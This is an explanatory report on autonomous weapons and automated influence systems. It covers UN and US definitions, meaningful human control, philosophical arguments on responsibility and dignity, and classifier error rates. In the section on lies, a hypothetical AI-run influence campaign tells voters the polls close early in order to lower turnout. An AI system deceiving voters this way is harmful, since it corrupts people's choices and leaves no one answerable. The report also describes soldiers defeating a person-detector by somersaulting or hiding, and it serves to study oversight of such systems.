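# Autonomous weapons and automated influence systems: near-term risks without machine consciousness, and how far humans keep control

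## What these systems are and what human control means

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. An automated influence system is software that writes, posts and adapts the messages of a persuasion campaign with little human input. In both cases, a person starts the system, and software then makes choices that soldiers or propagandists used to make one at a time.

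Human control depends on how much say that person has afterwards. Nearly every government says it wants human control over weapons, but governments disagree about what it requires.

### Identify, select, engage

The closest thing to an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a UN body that spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible international instrument. The 18 December 2025 version of its *Rolling text* defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying a target means matching sensor readings against a stored description, such as the heat and outline of a tank. Selecting means choosing one object over others, and engaging means using force against it.

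Under this definition, a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without this provision the category would probably be empty, because somebody always loads the target description, picks an area and launches the weapon. The criterion is whether anyone intervenes after that. If nobody does, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An autonomous weapon also doesn't have to use AI, since a radar, a speed threshold and a firing computer can be enough.

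The word "lethal" also needs explaining. In 2025, delegates argued over whether lethality is a property of a weapon or only an effect of using it, a dispute that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* covers draft by draft. They settled on a clause that includes systems in the definition even if they only damage objects or injure people.

The group revised the wording again before adopting its final report in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that delegations understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for.

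The American definition is close to this one but not identical. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, because the weapon would then pick which tanks to hit. In den Bosch drew almost the same distinction for the UN text, between a group that the people behind an attack have determined themselves and a class of objects from which the system chooses.

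### Mines, air defences, loitering munitions and target lists

Four familiar kinds of system show where these definitions bite.

Landmines are the oldest case that is hard to classify. Nobody chooses a mine's victim at the moment it explodes, which suggests autonomy, but a pressure plate only reacts to weight, which hardly counts as identifying or selecting a target. Some sea mines come closer because they respond only to the sound or magnetic signature of certain ships. The UN draft doesn't mention mines and leaves room to exclude some types of system later, while the US directive explicitly excludes mines. A simple mine is probably best treated as a borderline case. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reflects the similarity between mines and autonomous weapons. It contains a draft ban on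 autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that diplomats had earlier used to define anti-personnel mines.

An air-defence system in automatic mode meets the definition. On a warship with a gun such as the American Phalanx, the crew switches on the automatic mode, the radar picks up an object closing fast, and the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. The gun is still autonomous even though the crew chose the settings and can shut it down. The US Department of Defense calls such a weapon an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" and exempts it from senior-level review when it defends crewed ships or bases against objects that arrive too fast or in too great a number. On a literal reading of the chair's statement, the gun stays within the UN definition even when the crew fires it by hand, because it is still able to fire without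 approval.

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Whether it is autonomous depends on how it works and how people use it. If an operator watches the video feed and marks one vehicle, and onboard software only steers the drone in for the last stretch (terminal guidance), a person has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same airframe to search a valley for anything that matches a radar profile, the weapon is autonomous.

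Homing missiles that lock on after launch fall between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The US directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew operates and on what else the enemy has near the target. Under a test based on capability, the same missile might well count as autonomous.

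A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, drawing for instance on intercepted calls and drone footage, and formally leaves the decision to attack to a person. It falls outside the definition because it does not engage targets. It can identify them, and in a loose sense it selects them, but a person reads the list and orders a strike with some other weapon. The US directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons. A weapon that cues and prioritises targets counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, provided that an operator still decides which ones to engage.

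This is correct by definition, but it is a somewhat unsatisfying guide to risk. Software that supplies targets for hundreds of strikes may fall outside rules that cover a single defensive gun. The boundary also depends on the word "formally". If the person approves whatever appears on the screen, the list differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon, though the legal distinction remains.

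### Influence operations and who runs them

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a target population believes or does. States and political consultancies ran such operations with human staff long before language models existed, so the jobs AI does in a campaign matter more than whether the campaign uses AI at all.

In an AI-assisted campaign, people use a language model to translate slogans, draft dozens of versions of a comment or invent biographies for fake accounts, but they decide what to post, where and under which name. In an AI-run campaign, people set the aim and the audience, and software writes the posts, chooses whom to answer and adjusts its approach based on the reactions. Only an AI-run campaign counts as an automated influence system. An AI swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and coordinate towards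 a shared goal.

As with weapons, the distinction between assisted and system-run campaigns depends on who chooses each target and the moment to act. Real campaigns will often be mixed, for example with human-written articles and automated replies. A rough test is whether a campaign would continue if its staff stayed home for a week. An assisted campaign would stop, while a system-run one would continue and might drift in a direction its owners hadn't planned.

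### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement in weapons with three labels. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can watch and veto, and out of the loop if they do neither. The American categories roughly match these labels. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop.

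The labels describe a person's position in the process, but not what that person knows or can do. An officer who approves every strike on a software-generated list is "in the loop", even with only a few seconds for each entry and no view of the evidence behind it. Article 36 (2015), a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, had this situation in mind when it insisted that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

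An artillery shell such as the SMArt 155 releases submunitions that scan the ground below them for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. Nobody approves or vetoes targets after launch. But the gunners may know quite well how the sensor behaves, and the submunitions search a small patch of ground for a short time. If the gunners also have good reason to believe that only enemy armour is there, they arguably have more control over the outcome than the officer with the list does.

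Being "on the loop" can likewise mean very different degrees of control. A veto gives an operator little control unless they can recognise a mistake and intervene before the weapon fires.

### Meaningful human control and its American counterpart

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36, which used it in April 2013 to criticise confusion in British policy. A defence minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the control must be "meaningful" because a human sets some parameters for every mission, and that alone is clearly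 not enough.

Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to individual attacks. One attack may include several objects, but on this view control is no longer meaningful once a system conducts a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target and context.

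People soon dropped that qualifier. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that without it the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, IHRC, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets *without* meaningful human control. This makes the quality of control part of the weapon's definition. The UN wording keeps the two separate, which is more useful because one can first establish that a weapon is autonomous and then ask how well people control it.

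The American formula is a few months older. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) took effect in November 2012, and US policy still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately flexible. A commander can exercise judgment once, in deciding to send a weapon with known behaviour into a known area, and "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. There's a reasonable case for this flexibility, because a person on a ship under attack from a dozen missiles has no time to approve each shot. The objection is that a standard that adapts to every context may exclude nothing, and Article 36 had warned of this kind of slide towards less human control.

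Drafts in the UN talks up to 2026 combined the two vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This probably didn't settle much. Turkey, for example, accepted the final report on the understanding that it did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and the states have since given themselves two more years to develop an instrument, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

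### Four parts of control that one can check

People who use the rival phrases make much the same four practical demands, and an investigator can look for each of them in an experiment, an accident or a war.

1. Understanding the system. The people who use it know what it is likely to attack and where it is likely to fail. The GGE on LAWS draft provided for realistic testing and for training to this end, and the ICRC added that the weapon itself must be predictable and reliable, since nobody can foresee the behaviour of an erratic machine. (Negotiators later cut the references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).) One can check this by asking operators to predict what the system will do and comparing their answers with what it does.
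2. Time and information to decide. The person has long enough to think, and has evidence other than the machine's own recommendation. The seconds per decision are measurable, and so is the share of recommendations that people reject. A share near zero may mean that the software is excellent, or that nobody is really deciding. The second possibility is a symptom of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it.
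3. Power to limit or stop it. Before launch this means bounds on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, all of which appear in the UN draft. After launch it means a working way to deactivate the weapon, and an order that arrives before the harm does.
4. A person who answers for the result. The UN draft is blunt that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The practical check is whether one could have named the responsible person before the attack, and whether that person had the knowledge, the time and the means to act differently. Where nobody did, there may be a responsibility gap: a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, because a machine's behaviour intervened.

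A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't understand what they are looking at, and a commander may be formally accountable for an attack that no one had time to consider.

The same four checks apply to automated influence systems, with some differences. The owner of such a system may have only a vague idea of what it tells each of several thousand people. Switching off the accounts is easy, but nobody can take back a message that people have already read. And since these campaigns are usually covert, investigators often can't find out who is responsible for them.

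### What the definitions leave out

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or to be afraid. None of the definitions above mentions it. A weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets unaided, whether or not it experiences anything, and an influence system is automated if it writes and adapts its messages with little human input. In these texts, words such as "select" and "decide" refer to functions that a sensor, a processor and a trigger can perform, though the words can suggest an inner life. The four parts of control don't mention the machine's experience either. They concern what people know, what people can do and who answers for it.

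## Philosophical arguments: why harm needs no consciousness, and what its absence changes

A definition can safely leave out consciousness only if consciousness makes no difference to what people are worried about. A machine can do great harm without feeling anything, so a definition concerned only with danger can leave it out. But several philosophers think the machine's lack of experience matters a good deal when the worry is who answers for a death or whether the victim received any respect.

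### Competence and purpose

The argument that a machine can do harm without consciousness goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener described checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. A program adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board, such as pieces won and lost, based on which weights had accompanied wins in earlier games. Its moves could surprise the person who wrote it, though the procedure did not require it to want anything.

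Wiener worried that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand its mistake only after the damage is done, even if they have a working off switch. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he falls because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

He also worried about the goals machines are given. A bottle factory set to maximise production may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody buys. Similarly, a machine that learned from war games could win by the rules of the game but still lose the country, if those rules left out what people wanted from the war.

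The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. He imagines someone inspecting a program and finding that, when it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious should not change this prediction, which rests on what the program can do and what its objective is. On a smaller scale, a loitering munition that misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher kills the passengers whether or not it is conscious.

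This establishes that harm doesn't require consciousness. Consciousness might still affect the amount of harm, since experience might be part of what lets people understand a situation or hold back.

### Would feeling make a machine hold back?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that decisions about life and death in war may call for compassion and intuition, and that robots have neither. He doubted that a robot could tell whether a soldier was surrendering, or distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

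One of the two claims here is about ability. Perhaps only a being with experience can read a frightened person's intentions. If so, an unconscious weapon will be bad at recognising surrender, and good tests should reveal this. The lack of consciousness then matters because it makes the weapon less competent, which is broadly consistent with the short argument.

An autonomous weapon's lack of feeling can make it more dangerous, because it replaces a person who might have refused to fire. A soldier may recognise a lawful target and spare him anyway, or refuse to fire on a crowd. A designer can write rules for holding fire, but has to think of the circumstances in advance, and a government that wants to suppress its own population has no reason to include such rules. Heyns repeated an observation from the literature that robots don't question their commanders.

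But feelings also make people kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could in some respects obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, and proposed building in an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep their use of force within that law. Heyns's report granted that robots typically wouldn't act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only after the stranger does. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, read Arkin as concluding that deployment is morally permissible as long as robots would cause fewer deaths than human fighters.

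Arkin's claim is a conditional prediction. Fearlessness removes one cause of wrongful shootings but leaves others, such as a sensor that can't distinguish a rifle from a shovel. The advantage of shooting second comes mostly from the robot being expendable, so a vehicle operated remotely by a human has it too. Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether civilians would be safer, and they cite Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, as arguing that they would not. Philosophy can't settle this, but it does suggest measuring wrongful deaths per operation with and without the machines, under comparable conditions.

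### Sparrow's trilemma

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) centers on a case in which an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It has the facts and acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and the puzzle is who should face it when an AI is in control.

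Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in a war. Sparrow regards this as the least that combatants owe their enemies, since without it they treat them like vermin. It also has a practical side, because a rule against attacking civilians needs someone to apply to. A freak accident for which nobody is at fault doesn't break the condition, but a weapon that typically causes such deaths does.
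2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, the people who chose to use it took on that risk. And a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
3. The commander is not responsible either, once the machine really chooses its own targets. An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But orders only influence a truly autonomous machine, so the officer would be taking the blame for someone else's decision, or something else's.
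4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make its object suffer, and in a way that could move others to sympathy, or to remorse if the accused turned out to be innocent. One can dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but if it feels nothing, this only looks like punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, because it rules out programmers, commanders and machines. Step 4 depends on the machine's lack of experience. Sparrow thought that giving the machine this experience would defeat the purpose, because a machine that could suffer in the required way would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

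Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He expected military robots to enter the same grey area and stay there for the foreseeable future.

"Autonomous" means much more here than in the UN draft or the American directive. Steps 2 and 3 apply only to a machine with something like its own ends. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching fast enough has no such ends. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of his day were morally similar to long-range artillery. The trilemma therefore doesn't apply to every weapon that selects its own targets, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

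Sparrow's argument applies to more than autonomous weapons. He agreed that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected faster combat and jammed radio links to remove that person from the decision. He also described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it's unclear how much the pilot who trusted it is to blame. The same doubt applies to an officer who works from a software-generated target list.

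Step 4 relies on a link between punishment and suffering that Sparrow assumed rather than defended. Even if one rejects that link, it's hard to see how correcting the machine, as engineers do after any fault, would answer the relatives' demand that somebody account for the deaths. For existing machines, step 4 is probably the safest part of the argument, and critics have raised stronger objections to what Sparrow says about the commander.

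### Negligence and accepted risk

Simpson and Müller accept that children can do terrible things for which no one is fully responsible, but they deny that this carries over to war. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. Giving a dangerous task to something that can't yet be trusted with it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the outcome. On this view, the commanders and politicians who send a half-competent robot into battle are in Kony's position, or at least the careless adult's.

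This seems right about the people who decide to deploy, but it may not give Sparrow everything he asked for. Heyns's report notes that command responsibility traditionally applies when a commander knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander who can't understand the software may not meet that test. She might be guilty of recklessness in launching the aircraft without being guilty of murdering the prisoners. Much of the disagreement is about whether it's enough for someone to answer for the risk, or whether someone has to answer for the choice to kill these particular people.

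For less sophisticated machines, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame, but if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the blame falls on the builder. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

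Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame. The maker of the malaria drug mefloquine knows that some patients will hallucinate. It is responsible for this and may owe them compensation, but it isn't blameworthy if the drug is as safe as it ought to be. With robots, public authorities would have to set the required reliability, engineers meet it, and commanders stay within the conditions of use. Some civilians might still die without anyone being blameworthy, and Simpson and Müller think this can be permissible.

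The robots must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. The first condition answers the complaint that one side unfairly protects its soldiers by shifting danger onto foreign civilians. Lowering total deaths would not be enough to answer it. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. A policy that cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them, but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, lowers expected deaths to 11. This policy is objectionable because it makes a million people worse off. Now suppose a second policy removes the risk entirely for 10 million people and halves it for the others. Expected deaths fall to 10 and everyone gains, though unequally. Simpson and Müller think that sufficiently good robots would resemble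 the second policy, with the soldiers in the group that faces no risk.

The comparison's weakness is that it assumes the human army would otherwise have fought. Heyns warns in his report that if there isn't enough support for sending troops, the alternative to unmanned weapons may be no attack at all. Robots could then reduce deaths in each conflict but still increase total deaths by making conflicts more frequent.

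### Dignity and the right reasons

Heyns thought it might be inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall, and someone was ready to take responsibility. On this view, a human has to make the decision to use lethal force and feel the weight of it, even when the target is an enemy fighter. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Human Rights Council, as UN News reported in *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

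The philosopher Peter Asaro used a similar idea to argue, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), that states and individuals have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless human beings determine, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Heyns took Asaro to imply that deaths without such a determination are arbitrary, however accurate the machine.

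Campaigners often describe the wrong differently. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), from the women's peace organisation WILPF, locates it in the machine, because an inanimate object would determine when to take a life without being able to understand or respect that life's value.

The obvious objection is that an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either. Sparrow himself later adopted an argument from respect in *Robots and Respect* (2016). His critics' reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), contended that autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones don't differ in respect. If the people who launch a weapon have thought about whom it will kill, it isn't clear why the weapon's own lack of thought should be disrespectful to anyone. Someone killed by a soldier full of hatred also hardly dies with more dignity than someone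 killed by an autonomous weapon.

The objection mainly weakens WILPF's version. Asaro's duty concerns human judgment, and a person who aims a shell at a known position has exercised some. Asaro's difficulty is defining what counts as a case. When gunners fire submunitions at a column of tanks, they have judged the column but not each tank. If judging the column is enough, the duty permits some autonomous weapons, but if it isn't, the duty seems to rule out some weapons that armies already accept.

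Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give another argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnic group he hates. He breaks no rules and shoots only legitimate targets, but something still seems wrong with sending him. They suggest this is because soldiers should kill only for the right reasons. A robot can't act for the right reasons even if it makes the same decisions as a perfect soldier, because it doesn't act for moral reasons at all.

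It's unclear how far the comparison between the racist and the robot holds. The racist has bad reasons, while the robot may have none, as is normal for a weapon. If the robot is a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the people who sent it. The argument is strongest for machines that have taken over the moral judgment from people, and in those cases it gives some independent support to Asaro's demand that people keep that judgment.

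### Lies without a liar

An influence system sends voters in one district a message that the polls close at six, when they close at nine. Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A language model computes which words are likely to come next, after training that favours some kinds of answer over others, and philosophers disagree about whether this involves beliefs. If a belief is only an internal state that reflects the facts and guides behaviour, a model might have beliefs without experience. On stricter views it has no beliefs, so it can't lie.

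Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* suggests another description. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to whether his words are true and attends only to their effect. This fits a system built to lower turnout quite well, although "indifferent" can suggest a mind that might have cared. It's safer to say that nothing in the process depends on whether a claim is true, unless the builders made accuracy part of the goal. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, and automated campaigns give a practical reason to agree, since software can try a hundred stories and keep whichever works.

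A program that measures which messages make people act, and then sends more of them, will tend to find people's weaknesses. It will do so even if manipulation requires an intention to exploit those weaknesses, which an unconscious system may be incapable of having. The program's purpose is set by what it measures, so Wiener's warning to make sure that a machine's purpose is the one we really want applies to the choice of measure.

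The message's effect on voters doesn't depend on which theory of machine belief is correct. One voter may arrive at eight on some other errand and find out that the message was false, while another stays at home and never finds out. Voters' beliefs about the sender may well matter, since people might trust a message more if it seems to come from a neighbour, but the sender only has to seem to have a mind for that to happen.

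Blame is easy to place when a person approves each message, because that person is the liar and the model is closer to a printing press. In an AI-run campaign, the owner may have asked only for lower turnout and never seen the sentence about closing times, in which case no human told that lie. The case resembles Sparrow's bombed column, but the charge of negligence seems stronger here, because someone who orders a covert campaign and doesn't check what it tells people has little excuse for not foreseeing lies.

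### Tracking and tracing

We can ask who controls a machine without first deciding whether it has beliefs or deserves punishment. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for control.

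*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in hypothetical cases as well as the actual one. For example, it would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there. A system can give the right answers without tracking. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

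*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't avoid the crash by the time it happens but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Nobody has to watch the weapon at the moment of attack, as long as someone had this understanding earlier.

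A commander might send a loitering munition into a valley to destroy an air-defence radar, but not want it to strike if there are children beside the radar. The munition homes in on the radar's signal and cannot detect people, so it would strike even if children had gathered there.

Tracking fails because the munition didn't respond to a reason the commander had for calling off the attack. It would have done the same thing with or without the children. Engineers could add sensors and a way to abort, or the commander could use the munition only where children can't be, such as against warships far out at sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution, and suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists.

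Whether tracing fails depends on what people knew. Suppose the engineers knew about the limitation but assumed that dealing with it was the commander's job. The commander accepted responsibility for the strike but wrongly believed that the munition would turn away from people. Nobody both understood the limitation and accepted responsibility for the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a case like this as a responsibility gap. Sparrow's gap requires a machine with its own ends, but this one can arise from an ordinary weapon and a poor briefing, so a better briefing can close it.

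If the commander knows about the limitation and launches anyway because she doesn't care about the children, both conditions are still met. The munition responds to everything she wants it to respond to, and responsibility can be traced to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard human control as necessary for acting well but not sufficient. An atrocity can be under full human control, though someone can then be prosecuted for it.

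If the relevant reasons include those of the legislators who prohibited such attacks, and not only the commander's, the munition in this example fails the tracking condition after all. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count, or how reliably the munition must respond to them. People who disagree about the morality of a strike may therefore disagree about whether anyone controlled it.

### If a machine were conscious

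If the munition were conscious, neither condition would change, because both concern human reasons and human understanding. Wiener's and Russell's arguments would also stand. The misinformed voter would be no better off if the software were conscious, although the software might then count as lying.

Arkin's claim would be less secure if machines could feel, since they might then be capable of fear. They might also be capable of mercy, but they could have both capacities, only one, or neither.

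If machines were conscious, Sparrow's argument would change the most, because punishing a machine might be possible. Consciousness alone would not close the responsibility gap, though. Child soldiers can suffer, but they don't bear full responsibility because they don't understand the moral significance of what they do. A machine that could suffer but lacked this understanding would leave the gap open, and its owners would also have to worry about harming it.

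If the machine were conscious, only part of the dignity argument would weaken. WILPF's complaint that a machine can't respect the value of life would lose some of its force, but Asaro's demand for a human decision would be unaffected. A conscious machine might be able to act for the right reasons, but it could also act for terrible ones, like the racist soldier.

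## Technical analysis: how an autonomous weapon finds a target and how it goes wrong

An autonomous weapon can only strike what its sensors detect and its software classifies as a target. Its mistakes come from the sensors, the software, the instructions people give it and the place where they send it.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an officer wants to destroy military vehicles near a town, so she launches an autonomous loitering munition to search for them and attack one. In simplified form, the attack goes like this.

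1. The officer sets the limits. She chooses the type of target, the area and how long the munition may search. Engineers have already fixed much more, including the sensors and the software. The machine hasn't settled anything yet.
2. The sensors collect data. A camera records shapes, and an infrared sensor picks up the heat of engines. The officer has chosen where they search, but the munition's exact path, the weather and whoever happens to be on the road determine what they record.
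3. A classifier scores each object. A classifier is software that sorts objects into categories, usually a neural network that engineers have trained on thousands of labelled images. It might give a truck a score of 0.91 for "military vehicle" and a bus 0.12. People chose the categories and the training images, while the machine computes the scores. A score of 0.91 doesn't necessarily mean a 91% chance that the truck is military.
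4. A threshold turns a score into a target. If the threshold is 0.9, the truck becomes a target and the bus doesn't. Someone fixed that number in advance, but the machine settles which object on the ground passes it, and when. If several objects pass, the software applies another rule, such as taking the highest score.
5. Terminal guidance completes the strike. The software follows the truck from one camera frame to the next and steers the munition into it. People have fixed the size of the warhead and perhaps some conditions for breaking off. The machine settles the exact place and moment of impact. If the truck disappears behind a building, the software may pick up a different vehicle on the other side.

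The officer's last decision is to launch. After that, her control consists of the limits she set and her ability to predict what the munition will do within them.

### How a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose the classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The share of its targets that are military depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area. Here are the results for two areas with 1,000 vehicles each.

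| | 20 military vehicles | 200 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | about 20 | 16 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 49% | 92% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 97.4% |

In the first area, half of the flagged vehicles are civilian, so twenty munitions that each attacked a different flagged vehicle would hit about ten civilian ones. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 98%, because the classifier flags very few of the civilian vehicles in the area. In the second area, the overall accuracy is slightly lower, but a much smaller share of the flagged vehicles is civilian.

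Bayes' theorem explains the difference. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. In the first area the odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, so after a flag they are still slightly worse than even. In the second area they start at 1 to 4 and rise to almost 12 to 1. For 99 out of 100 flagged vehicles to be military, about two thirds of all vehicles in the area would have to be military.

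The officer can't improve the classifier, but she can narrow the search area. Suppose all 20 military vehicles are parked along one forest road, with 60 civilian vehicles nearby. If she limits the search to that road, the munition still flags 19 military vehicles but only about one civilian vehicle, so 94% of the vehicles it flags are military.

Searching for longer also adds wrong flags. If 100 new civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, each extra hour adds about two, even if no more military vehicles arrive. Restricting the target type reduces wrong flags because few civilian vehicles look like a tank. If searching only for tanks cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, the munition would flag about one of the 980 civilian vehicles in the first area.

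Another option is to raise the threshold. A stricter setting might detect only 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 0.2% of civilian ones. In the first area, it would flag 16 military vehicles and about two civilian ones. This is far safer for civilians, but the munition would miss four military vehicles instead of one, and a commander under attack may not accept that.

Limits on place, time and target type are therefore a form of control, even if nobody watches the strike. But they work only if the officer knows roughly who is in the area. If her intelligence is a day old and the military column has left, almost everything the munition flags will be civilian.

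### When conditions change

The figures of 95% and 2% hold only in conditions like those in which engineers measured them. Armies rarely publish test results for their weapons, but some results for related software are public.

Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported figures for Maven, a system the US military uses to find objects in drone and satellite images. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and roughly 30% in snow. If snow had a similar effect on the munition and the rate of wrong flags stayed the same, the munition would flag 6 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones in the first area.

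People can also mislead a classifier on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people while US Marines walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The training data had shown people walking, and none of these five looked like a person walking.

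A change of viewing angle can cause errors. In 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, but its confidence was around 90%. A high confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of error, because the wrong answers also receive high scores.

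In the *WILDS* benchmark (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort satellite images of buildings and land into 62 categories. They trained it on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It was right about 53% of the time overall, but only about 32% in Africa, its worst region. Software that an army tests at home could also be less accurate when used abroad.

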